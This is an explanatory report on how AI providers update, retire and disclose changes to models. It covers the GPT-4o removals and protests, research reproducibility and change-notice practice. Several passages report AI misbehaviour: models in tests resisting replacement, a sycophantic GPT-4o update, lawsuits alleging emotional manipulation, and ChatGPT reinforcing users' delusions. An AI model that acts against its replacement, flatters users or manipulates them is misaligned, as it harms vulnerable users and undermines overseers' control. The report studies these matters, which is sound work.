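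Still, the users were right in 2025 and again in 2026, and both times they noticed the problem before the company's tests detected it. Willison (2026) wrote that the complaints about Claude Code were "grounded in real problems". The best complaints included data. Stella Laurenzo, for example, analysed 6,852 session files with 234,760 tool calls and found that Claude Code had shifted from reading code first towards editing it straight away. InfoQ notes that Anthropic's account doesn't confirm everything in her analysis, though the symptoms match closely. Users who study their own logs can't fully separate changes in the model from changes in their work, but they can give engineers evidence to reproduce.

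Many users accused Anthropic of secretly weakening its models to save money. In September 2025, the company replied that it never lowered a model's quality because of demand, time of day or server load (quoted in Willison, 2025). The faults it described support this, since errors such as Thai characters appearing in English answers would not save money. But no outsider has been able to check the servers, so the denial rests on the company's word and the detail of its account.

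Whether Anthropic's 2026 denial that it ever intentionally degrades its models holds up depends on what counts as the model. In March the company lowered Claude Code's default effort because users had complained about long waits, though its own tests had shown that answers would be slightly less intelligent. The weights stayed the same, and a message in the product explained the change and let users switch back. But many users kept the new default, so Anthropic's deliberate change made Claude worse for them. When users notice a decline, it therefore makes sense to check the settings before suspecting the weights.

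If the settings are unchanged, it helps to send the same prompts to the same model through another platform. The corrupted output of August 2025 appeared on Anthropic's own service but not on third-party platforms. A customer with access to both could have compared them that week and shown that the fault was in Anthropic's servers.

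## People who rely on one version of a chatbot

People who use a chatbot through its app can do very little of this checking. Usually they cannot pin a snapshot, find out which one wrote an answer, or feasibly run hundreds of test cases. Developers can choose when to switch before the provider's deadline, but chat users may open an old conversation and find a different model continuing it. When OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in March 2026, it automatically moved existing conversations to GPT-5.3 or GPT-5.4, according to its *Model Release Notes*.

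Paying users can pick a model from a menu, but the model's behaviour can change while its name stays the same. On 22 January 2026 OpenAI made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational by editing its system prompt, and on 10 February it made the model's tone "more measured and grounded". It also shortened the default thinking time of GPT-5.2 Thinking on 10 January and accidentally lowered the "Extended" setting, so people who had chosen longer thinking got less of it for 25 days.

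ChatGPT may also switch models mid-conversation. In September 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that it could do so when the subject was sensitive or emotional, whichever model the user had picked. ChatGPT names the active model if users ask, but few would think to.

### The two removals of GPT-4o

According to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024 and kept it as ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. Many users liked its relaxed, warm manner. OpenAI had encouraged people to see it as a companion. On launch day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted the single word "her", the title of a film about a man who falls in love with an AI.

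On 7 August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. In the launch demonstration, OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy. Thousands of people protested, many under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying users. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "plenty of notice" before any future retirement, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI to retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT next month* (2026).

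OpenAI gave notice on 29 January 2026 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT 15 days later, on 13 February. It said it had brought the model back because some subscribers needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming and preferred the model's style and warmth. It also said that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 had better personalities and more ways to adjust them, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

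That figure supports OpenAI's claim that most people had moved on, but it understates how many would have chosen GPT-4o if it had been available to everyone. A petition of 2 February objected that ChatGPT kept switching people to GPT-5 and that free users couldn't select GPT-4o at all. If, say, 5% of users were paying, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the choice. Also, 0.1% of 100 million users is still 100,000 people.

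The point about better replacements is weaker, because OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT only 26 days after GPT-4o. Anyone who had switched from GPT-4o to GPT-5.1 soon had to switch again.

The campaign has continued with less success. 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology news outlet, describes a vigil outside OpenAI's offices on 28 February, where about thirty people gathered with hundreds of paper cranes. The main petition to keep GPT-4o in ChatGPT had 23,930 signatures by 11 October.

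Other models have since drawn similar protests. According to Qué!'s *OpenAI jubila GPT-5.6 y pone a GPT-6.2 Sol por defecto* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol reached ChatGPT on 9 July 2026, and OpenAI will retire GPT-5.6 there on 23 December, less than six months later. Blake (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* that some GPT-5.6 users consider its replacement, GPT-6.2, inferior.

### Attachment and practical dependence

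Two studies of #keep4o posts on X try to separate people who missed a companion from people who missed a tool. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) collected 1,482 English posts from 6 to 14 August 2025. Two researchers read all of them and agreed on ten categories. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment, such as friendship or grief, and 13% described practical dependence, such as a disrupted workflow. Both figures include the 6.3% of posts that expressed both.

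Practical and emotional losses are hard to separate, because nearly half of the posts about practical dependence also expressed attachment. One creative professional described GPT-4o as a business partner and called its sudden removal "a huge blow".

Lai also looked at what turned private complaints into demands for rights. A keyword search found 31 posts with strong language about lost choice, such as "forced" or "imposed". Sixteen of them (52%) also mentioned rights, consent or a say in decisions, compared with 15% of posts with little or no language about lost choice. Language about grief and friendship showed no such pattern. This suggests that people object to how a company removes a model as well as to losing it. However, 31 posts is a very small sample, and someone who writes about being forced is already close to making an argument about rights.

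Wu studied a much larger collection: 61,846 original posts in 38 languages, from August 2025 to March 2026. GPT-4o mini sorted them into categories that Wu had defined, with up to two reasons per post. Of the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, these shares gave each of the main ones:

| Reason | Share of posts |
|---|---:|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 36.7% |
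| Style and quality of the replies | 30.6% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29.2% |
| No equivalent alternative | 28.2% |
| Public value and ethics | 25.2% |
| Help with work or daily life, and a shared history | 11.4% |

Attachment is again well ahead of practical help, but the categories probably exaggerate the gap. A novelist who needs GPT-4o's prose style to finish a book could be counted under "style" or "no equivalent alternative", although the need is practical. The coding is also uncertain, so differences of a few points in the table mean little. Wu had one person and five models recode the reasons in 200 posts. For the main reasons, the person's agreement with the models' majority ranged from 0.52 to 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

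In 46% of the posts that included a demand, users wanted OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, and in 42% they wanted access to GPT-4o restored or maintained. In about 21%, they objected to changes such as routing and stricter safety behaviour while GPT-4o was still available. In only 1% did they ask for compensation or similar redress.

Neither study can show how many ChatGPT users the removal harmed. Lai's posts came from 381 accounts and Wu's from 6,270, and all of these users chose to post under a protest hashtag. Someone who quickly replaced the model with another useful tool had little reason to post. The comments selected in *The GPT-4o Shock Emotional Attachment to AI Models* (2025) are also mixed. One Japanese user had cried all morning, while an English-speaking user complained that the new version struggled with reasoning.

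### Were the newer models colder?

Many protesters said that GPT-4o's successors had lost their empathy. Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested this in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, using 14 scripted conversations about subjects such as grief, panic attacks and suicidal thoughts. They ran each script five times on GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, producing 2,100 replies. Another language model scored each reply from 1 to 10.

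| What the score measures | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding harmful or unqualified advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy could be due to chance, while the other two changes were statistically significant. Some conversations showed much larger differences than the averages. In the early messages of a conversation with a child who was self-harming, GPT-4o scored 3.6 for recognising the crisis, while GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8. In the conversation about panic attacks, GPT-5-mini scored 7.64 for the safety of its advice, against 9.68 for GPT-4o.

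The study is better evidence about safety than about warmth. Keeman and Keeman gave all three models a system prompt telling them to be warm, which may have removed the difference users had noticed. They also used the API instead of ChatGPT, tested GPT-5-mini instead of the full GPT-5, and scored the replies with their own company's software. Users who miss GPT-4o's jokes, or the way it played along with a story, may not be talking about empathy in the clinical sense.

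### Whether to replace a model people love

People can be fond of a model that is bad for them. In April 2025, OpenAI released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o that users in its test had seemed to like. In November 2025, seven lawsuits alleged that GPT-4o had emotionally manipulated users in long conversations. If newer models are better at recognising a crisis, users who stay on the old model miss that protection, and those most attached to the old model may need the protection most. Most users gain from the new model without doing anything.

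Keeping old models available takes up capacity that new ones need, and Anthropic says the cost is roughly proportional to the number of models it serves.

The people who want to keep a model have a good case too. They built routines around a product whose maker had advertised its personality, and they had no test period or say in the timing. According to 量子位, which cites a report in Forbes, some autistic users relied on GPT-4o to sort out their feelings and put them into words. An abrupt change could harm someone who depends on a chatbot this way, even if the new model is safer on average. Neither Lai nor Wu measured what happened to people's health or work afterwards, so their studies don't show how common such harm was.

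Safety also can't explain why OpenAI removed GPT-4o so quickly either time. The company's January 2026 notice gave other reasons, and it kept the model available to developers and, for a while, to business customers. Developers may be less vulnerable than lonely people in a chat app, so this doesn't show that GPT-4o was safe for everyone, but it does suggest that a few more weeks would have been acceptable. It was reasonable to retire GPT-4o at some point, but OpenAI shouldn't have removed it overnight in August 2025, and the 15 days it gave users in 2026 are hard to describe as "plenty of notice".

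### What each remedy preserves

A provider can soften a change in several ways, which differ a lot in what users keep:

| Remedy | What the user keeps | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Advance notice | Time to finish work and look for a replacement | Serving the old model a little longer |
| Transition period | Both models for a fixed time | Capacity for two models |
| Personality settings | Some of the old tone | Little, but other behaviour still changes |
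| Continued paid access | The old model, on the provider's terms | Capacity for every model kept, and its old faults |
| Released weights | The old model, permanently | The provider can no longer correct or withdraw it |

Notice is the cheapest, and OpenAI has given very different amounts of it in ChatGPT:

| What leaves ChatGPT | End date | Notice |
|---|---|---:|
| GPT-4o, first removal | 7 August 2025 | None |
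| GPT-4o, second removal | 13 February 2026 | 15 days |
| GPT-4.5 | 27 June 2026 | 30 days |
| o3 | 26 August 2026 | 90 days |
| GPT-5.5 | 14 October 2026 | About 4 weeks |
| Standard and Advanced Voice Mode | 11 December 2026 | 31 days |
| GPT-5.6 | 23 December 2026 | About 4 weeks |

The GPT-5.5 retirement date comes from Jin (2026), in *Новую GPT-5.5 уже отправляют на пенсию. Модель исчезнет из ChatGPT 14 октября*. People can also depend on parts of a product other than the text model, such as a voice mode. The petition *Keep ChatGPT Standard Voice Mode & All 9 Voices Permanent* asks OpenAI to keep the standard mode alongside the new one because customers rely on it for work, education and accessibility.

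A month is long enough to finish a document, or to say goodbye to the old model, which some people in Lai's study wished they had been able to do. Users can also save ten ordinary requests that the old model answered well, then try them on the new one. Ten requests are too few for statistical conclusions, but they may show that the new model refuses a favourite task or handles a story very differently.

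That test is easier when both models are available. After GPT-4o returned, paying users had both for about six months, but OpenAI didn't announce an end date until the last two weeks, so they couldn't plan around one. Business, Enterprise and Edu customers could still use GPT-4o in custom GPTs, their own tailored versions of ChatGPT, for another 49 days, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* describes a setting that keeps some older models available during a limited transition. Individual subscribers would benefit from something similar to this existing setting.

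Personality settings let users choose a style such as "Friendly" and adjust warmth and enthusiasm. The equal empathy scores in Keeman and Keeman's test suggest that newer models can be about as supportive as older ones when told to be warm. But a setting can't restore the old model's judgement, humour or habits, and the provider can change the model even if the setting stays the same.

Some people will not accept a substitute for the chatbot they rely on. Lai cites a 2024 study by Jaime Banks of the closure of Soulmate, a companion app. Some users tried to recreate their companion on another service, while those who saw it as inseparable from the app grieved as if it had died. Most #keep4o protesters seem closer to the second group, since only 2.3% of the posts Wu analysed were mainly about alternatives or how to switch to them. Tools for exporting a chat history would help the first group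 much more than the second.

### Continued access and Anthropic's commitments

Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI in promising to preserve old models. Its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) promises to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. It does not promise that chat users will be able to keep using those models. The company's reasons were that retiring models can harm users and researchers, that models in tests have sometimes misbehaved when faced with replacement, and that models might conceivably have interests of their own.

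Anthropic also promised to interview each model before retirement and record any preferences it expresses, but did not promise to act on them. Claude Sonnet 3.6's responses in a trial interview included a request for more support for users attached to a particular model. Anthropic then published a support page about moving between models.

Preserving a retired model's weights makes it possible to bring the model back but doesn't entitle anyone to use it. So far Anthropic has announced continued access for one retired model, Claude Opus 3. It retired the model on 5 January 2026 but kept it in the Claude app for all paying users and on the API by request, as *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains. It also gave the model a newsletter for weekly essays, after Opus 3's interview answers included a wish to share its "musings". Anthropic chose Opus 3 partly because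 so many users and researchers were fond of it, and has not committed to doing the same for every model.

Anthropic has retired seven more models from its API since then. Its 60 days' notice is a clear minimum, but the retirement dates it publishes cover the API and cloud services, not the Claude app. A subscriber who depends on a current Claude model therefore has no published date to plan around, and can only hope that the model might return some day.

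Continued paid access still seems the best remedy for people who need one particular model, and a provider could charge extra for it, as with the API. The provider would also have to decide what to do about the model's faults. Sending sensitive conversations to a newer model, as OpenAI did, protects some users but takes the old model away from others when they most want it.

The API is an imperfect substitute for ChatGPT. Wu points out that OpenAI removed chatgpt-4o-latest, the API name for ChatGPT's version of GPT-4o, on 17 February 2026. The newest fixed snapshot of GPT-4o is from November 2024, so people who moved to the API to keep their chatbot got an older version, which they will lose in January 2027.

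### Releasing the weights

Some campaigners would rather not depend on OpenAI at all. In July 2026, a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights group asked OpenAI to release the weights of the March 2025 version of GPT-4o under a licence that allows almost any use. The coalition argued that OpenAI had rated GPT-4o as low risk for cybersecurity, biological threats and autonomy in its August 2024 safety report.

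That argument doesn't address the main worry. The lawsuits are about emotional manipulation, which none of the three ratings covers, and the report predates the version the coalition wants. If OpenAI released the weights, it could not add safeguards to other people's copies or withdraw them. Most users would also need a company to run the model for them, and Gao and colleagues found with Llama that hosts don't always serve the published weights unchanged.

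Relatively few protesters have asked for long-term preservation or independent use. These demands appeared in 3.5% of the posts with a demand in Wu's study, and by October a petition to release GPT-4o for research had 472 signatures. As a fallback, the coalition asks OpenAI to promise not to delete the weights, as Anthropic has already promised for its own models. This request is much easier to grant because storing a model is cheap compared with serving it. The promise would also make it possible to restore access later. 量子位 reported that OpenAI had not responded as of 11 October.

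## Keeping research valid when the model changes

Like the GPT-4o campaigners, researchers who use a commercial model as an instrument can't keep it once the provider retires it, so nobody can repeat their study exactly. If the provider updates the model halfway through a study, the researchers may mistake the effects of the update for a change in whatever they were measuring. If a model graded the results, scores from its successor may not be comparable with the old ones.

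Retiring a model can also stop researchers from correcting their own mistakes. An earlier version of *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reported that models from DeepSeek and Zhipu were "structurally" inaccessible. The researchers now think it more likely that their software timed out after 60 seconds, before these reasoning models had finished answering. They couldn't confirm this because ten of the fifteen models in the original study, including the ones they needed, were no longer available by mid-July 2026.

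### How many results depend on retired models

Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, went through 74,029 papers on language technology from 2018 to 2026 and listed the models that each one used. They found 20,575 papers that used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. This was the state of those models in June 2026:

| Closed models used in the paper | Papers | Share |
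|---|---:|---:|
| At least one deprecated | 14,723 | 71.6% |
| At least one shut down | 7,067 | 34.3% |
| All shut down | 1,348 | 6.6% |

The last row shows the clearest losses, since a paper that compares six models can usually withstand the loss of one. The dates are also partly guesswork. Authors gave the exact snapshot in only 14% of their mentions of closed models, so Dong and colleagues often had to rely on a family name such as "GPT-4". Snapshots in the same family can have different retirement dates. OpenAI, for instance, set an earlier date for the first GPT-4o snapshot than for the later ones.

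An older survey, *Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (2024), used a looser standard that required papers to report either the model version or the dates of the experiments. Only 40% of peer-reviewed papers and 23% of preprints met it.

*Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues, 2026) found 8,931 mentions of specific models in biomedical abstracts published up to March 2026. In 42% of them, the model had been retired before publication or was due to be retired within two years after it. In 256 cases, the model was already retired when the paper appeared. This was true of a third of the papers that used Claude Sonnet 3.5.

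The 42% figure is already out of date. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini had no retirement date when Wolfrath and colleagues checked in July 2026, but OpenAI has since set it for 14 January 2027. If papers on these two models were spread over time like the other papers, the share is now about 53%.

Naming the snapshot would help only some of these studies. In *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance*, Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) started with 85 software engineering papers presented in 2024. Of the 69 that used OpenAI models, 18 seemed to come with usable code and data. Only five were complete enough to run, and the researchers fully reproduced none of them, though some results from two of them came close. Most of the 69 studies therefore could not be rerun even with the original model.

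### ChatGPT-5 in August and October

In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) studied how ChatGPT responds to people drifting into delusions or conspiracy theories. They wrote 14 opening messages, including one from somebody who had slept for two hours and believed that lifts were stopping at whichever floor they thought of. Another model, Kimi K2, then played the user for 20 turns. The researchers used each opening message with ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5, both in the app and through the API, which made 56 conversations.

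Two research assistants and a GPT-5 snapshot graded every reply for four harmful behaviours (sycophancy, escalation, reinforcing a delusion and harmful advice) and four helpful ones (pushing back, calming things down, changing the subject and suggesting outside help). Each instance counted for one to three points, depending on its strength.

To see whether the models had changed, the researchers compared their API results from early October 2025 with mid-August results from SpiralBench, the benchmark from which they had borrowed the prompts and much of the software. Both tests accessed ChatGPT-5 under the name gpt-5-chat-latest, and GPT-5 graded both. In August, ChatGPT-5 scored roughly ten times as high for harmful behaviour as for helpful behaviour. In October, the ratio was roughly reversed. ChatGPT-4o's scores hardly changed.

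The direction of this change is more certain than its size. The research assistants, who graded only the October conversations, gave ChatGPT-5 an average of 5.05 points per turn for helpful behaviour and 1.95 for harmful behaviour, a ratio of 2.6, which is well below ten.

The most likely cause is an update to the model behind the name. According to OpenAI's documentation, gpt-5-chat-latest pointed to whichever GPT-5 snapshot ChatGPT was using, and OpenAI changed that snapshot on 3 October to make it respond better to people in distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the versions of 15 August and 3 October on difficult conversations with signs of delusion, psychosis or mania. The share of acceptable replies rose from 27.3% to 92.6%. The stable scores for ChatGPT-4o also make it less likely that a change in the simulated user or the grader was the cause.

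This isn't proof, because Kirgis and colleagues date their tests only to "early October", and some conversations could have taken place before the update reached the API. They also sent the requests through OpenRouter, another company whose systems could have changed. They write that the behaviour changed although the version stayed the same, but they know only that the model's name stayed the same.

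OpenAI announced this change in ChatGPT's release notes the same day, but its API changelog has no entry for gpt-5-chat-latest between August and October 2025, so a researcher who followed only the changelog would have missed it. OpenAI handled a similar change better in January 2026, when it pointed gpt-realtime-mini at a new snapshot and listed the old snapshot's name for anyone who still needed it.

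Both sets of results may well be correct. But a paper that reported the August results as a finding about "ChatGPT-5" would have been misleading by October, and its readers could not have known.

### When a model grades the results

Many studies now use a language model as a judge, because people are too slow or expensive to grade thousands of answers. A judge doesn't have to be perfect to detect a change. One that is too lenient about flattery will be too lenient both before and after an update, so the error largely cancels out when researchers compare the two scores. Kaplan adds that the judge will still miss a change that falls entirely within its blind spots.

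The judge's errors no longer cancel out when the judge changes. Suppose a team tracks how often chatbots flatter their users, and its judge flags flattery in 30% of the old chatbot's replies. The provider then retires the judge, and its successor flags 22% of the new chatbot's replies. When the team runs the new judge on the old chatbot's saved replies, it flags 20%. Measured by the new judge alone, flattery has risen by two points, whereas comparing the old judge's 30% with the new judge's 22% would show a fall of eight.

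The team can discover this only if it saved the replies as well as the scores. A gap of that size is plausible, given how differently GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 mini graded the same passages for Yu and colleagues.

Kirgis and colleagues will soon face the same problem. On 11 December 2026, OpenAI will shut down the GPT-5 snapshot that graded their conversations. Anybody who adds a third set of results after that will need a new judge model and have to regrade the first two sets with it.

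Even a team that can keep the same judge indefinitely can't rely on it alone. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (Trišović, 2026) cites work by Singh and colleagues showing that judges trained on the output of today's models transfer poorly to later ones. It therefore helps to have people grade a sample of the answers and to keep their grades, so that the team can check each new judge against them. One grader is not enough, because people can grade the same answers differently. In the ChatGPT study, the two research assistants' totals for helpful and harmful behaviour correlated less with each other (0.52) than with GPT-5's (0.65 and 0.67).

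### Why a temperature of zero doesn't hold a model fixed

To make a study repeatable, researchers often set the temperature to 0 or supply a seed, a number that fixes the random draws. Both settings affect the sampling code, not the weights. They reduce variation within one snapshot, though Nicholson's tests show they may not remove it. As Abraham and Bucknall point out, neither setting guarantees that the provider will still be serving the same snapshot later.

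A temperature of 0 can exaggerate the effect of a small update. Suppose an old snapshot gives "yes" a probability of 51% and "no" 49%, and a new one reverses the two figures. At a temperature of 1, the share of "yes" answers falls by two percentage points, but at 0 the model goes from always answering "yes" to always answering "no".

Researchers can no longer change the sampling temperature on newer Claude models. Anthropic removed temperature, top_p and top_k from the API version dated 2026-10-21, and requests to that version return an error if they include any of the three. (Top_p and top_k limit how many of the most likely tokens the sampling code can choose from.) Earlier API versions reject only non-default values, and only on Claude 4.7 and later models and on Claude Mythos Preview. Someone who wants to repeat a temperature-0 study on Claude Opus 4.6 therefore needs an earlier API version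 as well as the old model.

For newer models, the practical answer is to ask each question several times and report how much the answers vary.

### A procedure for a durable study

| When | What to do |
|---|---|
| Before the study | Choose a pinned snapshot, and check that its retirement date leaves time for peer review |
| | Decide what readers will be able to do once the model has gone |
| First day | Record the snapshot, host, API version, prompts, tools, reasoning level, sampling settings and output limit |
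| | Run a control set of about 100 prompts twice |
| Throughout | Save every raw response with its date |
| | Repeat some of the control prompts every week |
| | Put the study's questions to an open-weight model as well |
| Last day | Run the whole control set again |
| Publication | Release the prompts, code and responses |
| | State which version and dates the conclusion covers |

The two runs on the first day show how much answers vary when the version stays the same. If 6 of 100 answers differ between those runs and 20 differ between the first day and the last, the model or something around it has probably changed. The team should then report the earlier and later results separately instead of pooling them.

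The weekly checks matter because a fault can appear and disappear during a study. The sampling fault in Claude Haiku 3.5 in 2025 lasted almost two weeks, so a two-month study that ran its control prompts only at the start and end could have missed it.

Long after a provider retires a model, other researchers can regrade its raw responses, check for errors in the software that processed them, or use them to study new questions. Raw responses would also be the best evidence in the dispute over gpt-4o-2024-08-06.

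The open-weight model serves as a second control. If its scores stay the same while the commercial model's scores change, the prompts, the simulated user and the judge are unlikely to be responsible. ChatGPT-4o served roughly the same purpose in the comparison of August and October, but it was a weaker control because its name was also an alias.

Dong and colleagues propose a checklist for authors that covers much of this. They compared it with four existing checklists from machine learning conferences, language research and behavioural science. None of the four includes a question about whether the provider still serves the model, or how anyone could replicate the work after the provider retires the model. To address replication, authors can release their outputs, name an open-weight substitute and report its results, or simply state that exact replication will be impossible. The last option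 takes almost no work and would spare other researchers a wasted attempt.

Collecting the data early is also wise, because access can end without the usual notice. Dong and colleagues give the example of the US government suspending access to Anthropic's Fable model in 2026.

### Open weights or the product people use

Nobody can update or withdraw weights that a researcher has already downloaded. The two surveys of retired models both used a language model to extract the names of other models from papers. Dong and colleagues used an open-weight Gemma model and then repeated the work with Qwen, which agreed with it 96.7% of the time. Others can rerun both extractions, but Wolfrath and colleagues used gpt-4o-2024-08-06, which OpenAI will retire in January.

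Even an open-weight model's behaviour stays fixed only if the researcher controls how it runs, so a paper should report the exact checkpoint, the numerical precision and the version of the software that ran it.

The harder problem is that an open-weight model may not resemble the products people use. The median size of the open-weight models in Dong and colleagues' survey, where papers reported it, was 8 billion parameters. That may be enough for sorting documents, and Wolfrath and colleagues cite studies in which open-weight models were competitive with commercial ones at summarising medical evidence and reading radiology reports. But if an 8-billion-parameter model encourages delusions, that is very weak evidence that ChatGPT does too.

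The commercial API may not represent the app either. ChatGPT-4o scored 12.7 points per turn for harmful behaviour through the API, against 7.4 in the app. The gap was much smaller for ChatGPT-5, which scored 1.95 through the API and 2.26 in the app. A study of what happens to chatbot users should therefore test the app, even though researchers have the least control over the version there. Nobody will be able to repeat such a study exactly, but it can still be a valuable record of how a widely used product behaved in a particular month, if the paper presents it that way.

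When researchers use a model only as a tool, for example to label documents, an open-weight model seems the better default if it passes an accuracy test. But using one won't keep a study current. Trišović tracked the use of 62 models in scientific papers and measured how long each model's use stayed above half its peak. That period was 23% shorter with each later release year, and release year predicted it better than whether the weights were open. Recent models have had less time to show lasting use, which could exaggerate the trend, but the result held when Trišović excluded the youngest models.

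### Access to retired models

Researchers who need a closed model after it has been retired depend on its provider for access. Anthropic acknowledges that retiring a model prevents researchers from using it for "ongoing and comparative studies". It hopes to make past models publicly available again but gives no date, and Claude Opus 3 is still the only retired model for which it has announced continued access. The dedicated capacity that OpenAI sometimes sells is probably too expensive for most university groups. Some researchers can gain a few months by moving to a cloud service that retires the model later, though they should rerun their control set there first.

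A provider could also, at fairly low cost, load a retired model for one or two weeks a year and run requests that researchers had submitted in advance. The model would occupy expensive chips only during that time, which answers most of the objection about capacity. The provider would have to preserve the old system prompt and serving software along with the weights, because the weights alone would not recreate the service people had used. It would also need an independent way of choosing who gets access, since some of the most useful studies will be critical of the company.

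## What providers disclose and what the law requires

Researchers depend on what providers publish about updates to report which version they studied, and teams depend on it to explain sudden changes in their results. Large providers now publish long safety reports when they launch a model, but far less about later changes to it. Outsiders generally can't confirm that the model answering a given request is the one described in the safety report. European and Californian laws cover some updates, but they don't require public notice every time a model's behaviour changes.

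### What belongs in a change notice

A useful notice gives the version, the date, the layer that changed, any known regressions and the tests that the provider ran again.

A change notice should give both the old and the new model identifier, so that customers can tell whether they use the affected model. It should also give the date, so that they can compare the change with their own logs. A gradual rollout needs a start and an end date, because in between, two customers can get different models under the same name. The notice should also specify which layer changed, whether that is the weights, a classifier, a default setting or something else, because pinning protects customers only from new weights.

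Disclosing known regressions saves customers the most work, since it shows them where to test first. The list of tests should also mention important ones that the provider did not rerun, or readers may assume that the old results still apply. According to *The Moving Target*, developers routinely carry the same trust score from one checkpoint to the next in their model cards, without recording when they measured it.

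All of this fits into a short paragraph, as in this invented notice:

> On 14 May, from 09:00 to 17:00 UTC, we replaced the safety classifier for chemistry questions in example-2-0301, in both the API and the app. The weights, identifier and system prompt stay the same. False alarms on school chemistry fell from 4.1% to 1.2% in our tests, but rose from 0.5% to 0.8% for questions in Polish. We reran the chemistry and jailbreak tests, but not the coding tests. The old classifier is no longer available.

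### Three notices from autumn 2026

Real notices usually contain only some of this. Two of these come from OpenAI's API changelog and one from DeepSeek's:

| | OpenAI, 25 September | DeepSeek, 17 October | OpenAI, 24 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name customers call | gpt-6-sol, gpt-6-luna | deepseek-flash | chat-latest |
| New version identified | No | Yes, V4.1-Flash-1017 | No |
| Layer changed | Image encoding | Not stated | Not stated |
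| Change in behaviour | Better image understanding | Shorter output, higher scores | Not stated |
| Known regressions | None listed | None listed | None listed |
| Tests rerun | None listed | 11 benchmarks | None listed |

In its September notice, OpenAI reported a bug that had made two models worse at understanding images. It advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations, but did not say how much worse the results had been. OpenAI fixed the bug three days after releasing the models and kept the same identifiers, so customers who had tested the models on images on the first day had outdated results that the model names did not distinguish from current ones.

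DeepSeek's notice has the most numbers. Ten of its 11 benchmarks also appeared in the September announcement of V4.1-Flash, and all ten scores rose. The September announcement had 19 results, and the nine missing in October include all three security tests (CyberGym, SEC-Bench Pro and ExploitGym) and the competition mathematics test. DeepSeek may not have rerun them, or some scores may have fallen, and a customer who uses the model for security work can't tell which.

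The November entry has nearly the same text as OpenAI's August and October entries, with little changed except the model OpenAI recommended for production. It links to another page but does not itself describe any difference in behaviour.

A provider may also disclose an update only when withdrawing it. In June 2025, OpenAI announced in its ChatGPT release notes that it was withdrawing an o4-mini snapshot it had deployed less than a week earlier, because automated monitoring had detected more flagged content. The release notes have no entry for the deployment itself. About a month earlier, OpenAI had promised to announce even subtle updates.

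### The Silent Updates Scorecard

In August 2026, Abraham and Bucknall compared disclosure across the industry in their Silent Updates Scorecard. They assessed nine companies that sell access to their own models on 29 questions, covering subjects such as version names, changelogs, retirement and safety reports. They assessed seven companies that host other developers' models on four further questions. One researcher scored every company using public documents and ordinary API access, and the other then checked whether the evidence supported the scores.

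The nine providers scored 16.4 points on average, which the paper gives as 44.4% of the maximum of 37. Two of them have no comparable chat app and could score at most 35, so averaging each company's own percentage gives 45.0%. OpenAI scored the most points, with 23, and Meta the fewest, with 8. Cohere scored 22 out of 35, a slightly higher percentage than OpenAI's.

The separate answers are more informative than the totals:

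| What the provider does | Providers out of nine |
|---|---:|
| Uses version or date identifiers | 9 |
| Publishes safety results as numbers | 7 |
| Compares safety between versions | 6 |
| Documents a snapshot that customers can pin | 5 |
| Publishes a full map from aliases to snapshots | 2 |
| Flags safety-relevant changes in its changelog | 2 |
| Names the exact snapshot it evaluated | 1 |
| Lets outsiders confirm that this snapshot is the one served | 0 |

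Eight of the nine providers have a changelog, but only three or four use it to describe changed behaviour in an existing version. The paper gives the count as both "four of nine" and 3/9 in the same sentence. The provider-level scores in its public dataset should show which is right.

Providers disclose less about the models in their chat apps than about those in their APIs. None of the seven companies that offer both discloses which dated snapshot its chat app is using, and only Mistral includes chatbot updates in its developer changelog.

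One researcher scored the companies. A second audited the evidence but did not score them independently, so the rate of disagreement between raters is unknown. Differences of one or two points between companies therefore mean little. The zeros are more reliable because the researchers searched for counterexamples to each one. The scores measure only what companies make public. Meta's API was partly restricted during the study, which limited what could count in its favour.

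Six of the seven hosts scored three points out of four and Fireworks AI scored two, so the scores barely distinguish them. A customer choosing a host would learn more from the answers to individual questions, such as whether the host discloses numerical precision.

### From the safety report to the served model

A safety report is evidence about the model that the company tested. To apply the report to an answer from the API, an outsider needs to know which snapshot that was, whether the API still offers it, and whether the API is actually serving it.

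OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 gives safety scores for several variants, under names such as gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main, but the API offers dated snapshots such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. Abraham and Bucknall point out that the card does not link the two sets of names, so an auditor who calls the dated snapshot can't tell which safety scores apply to it. OpenAI's usage policies don't help with this either, because they cover the whole service and not a particular version.

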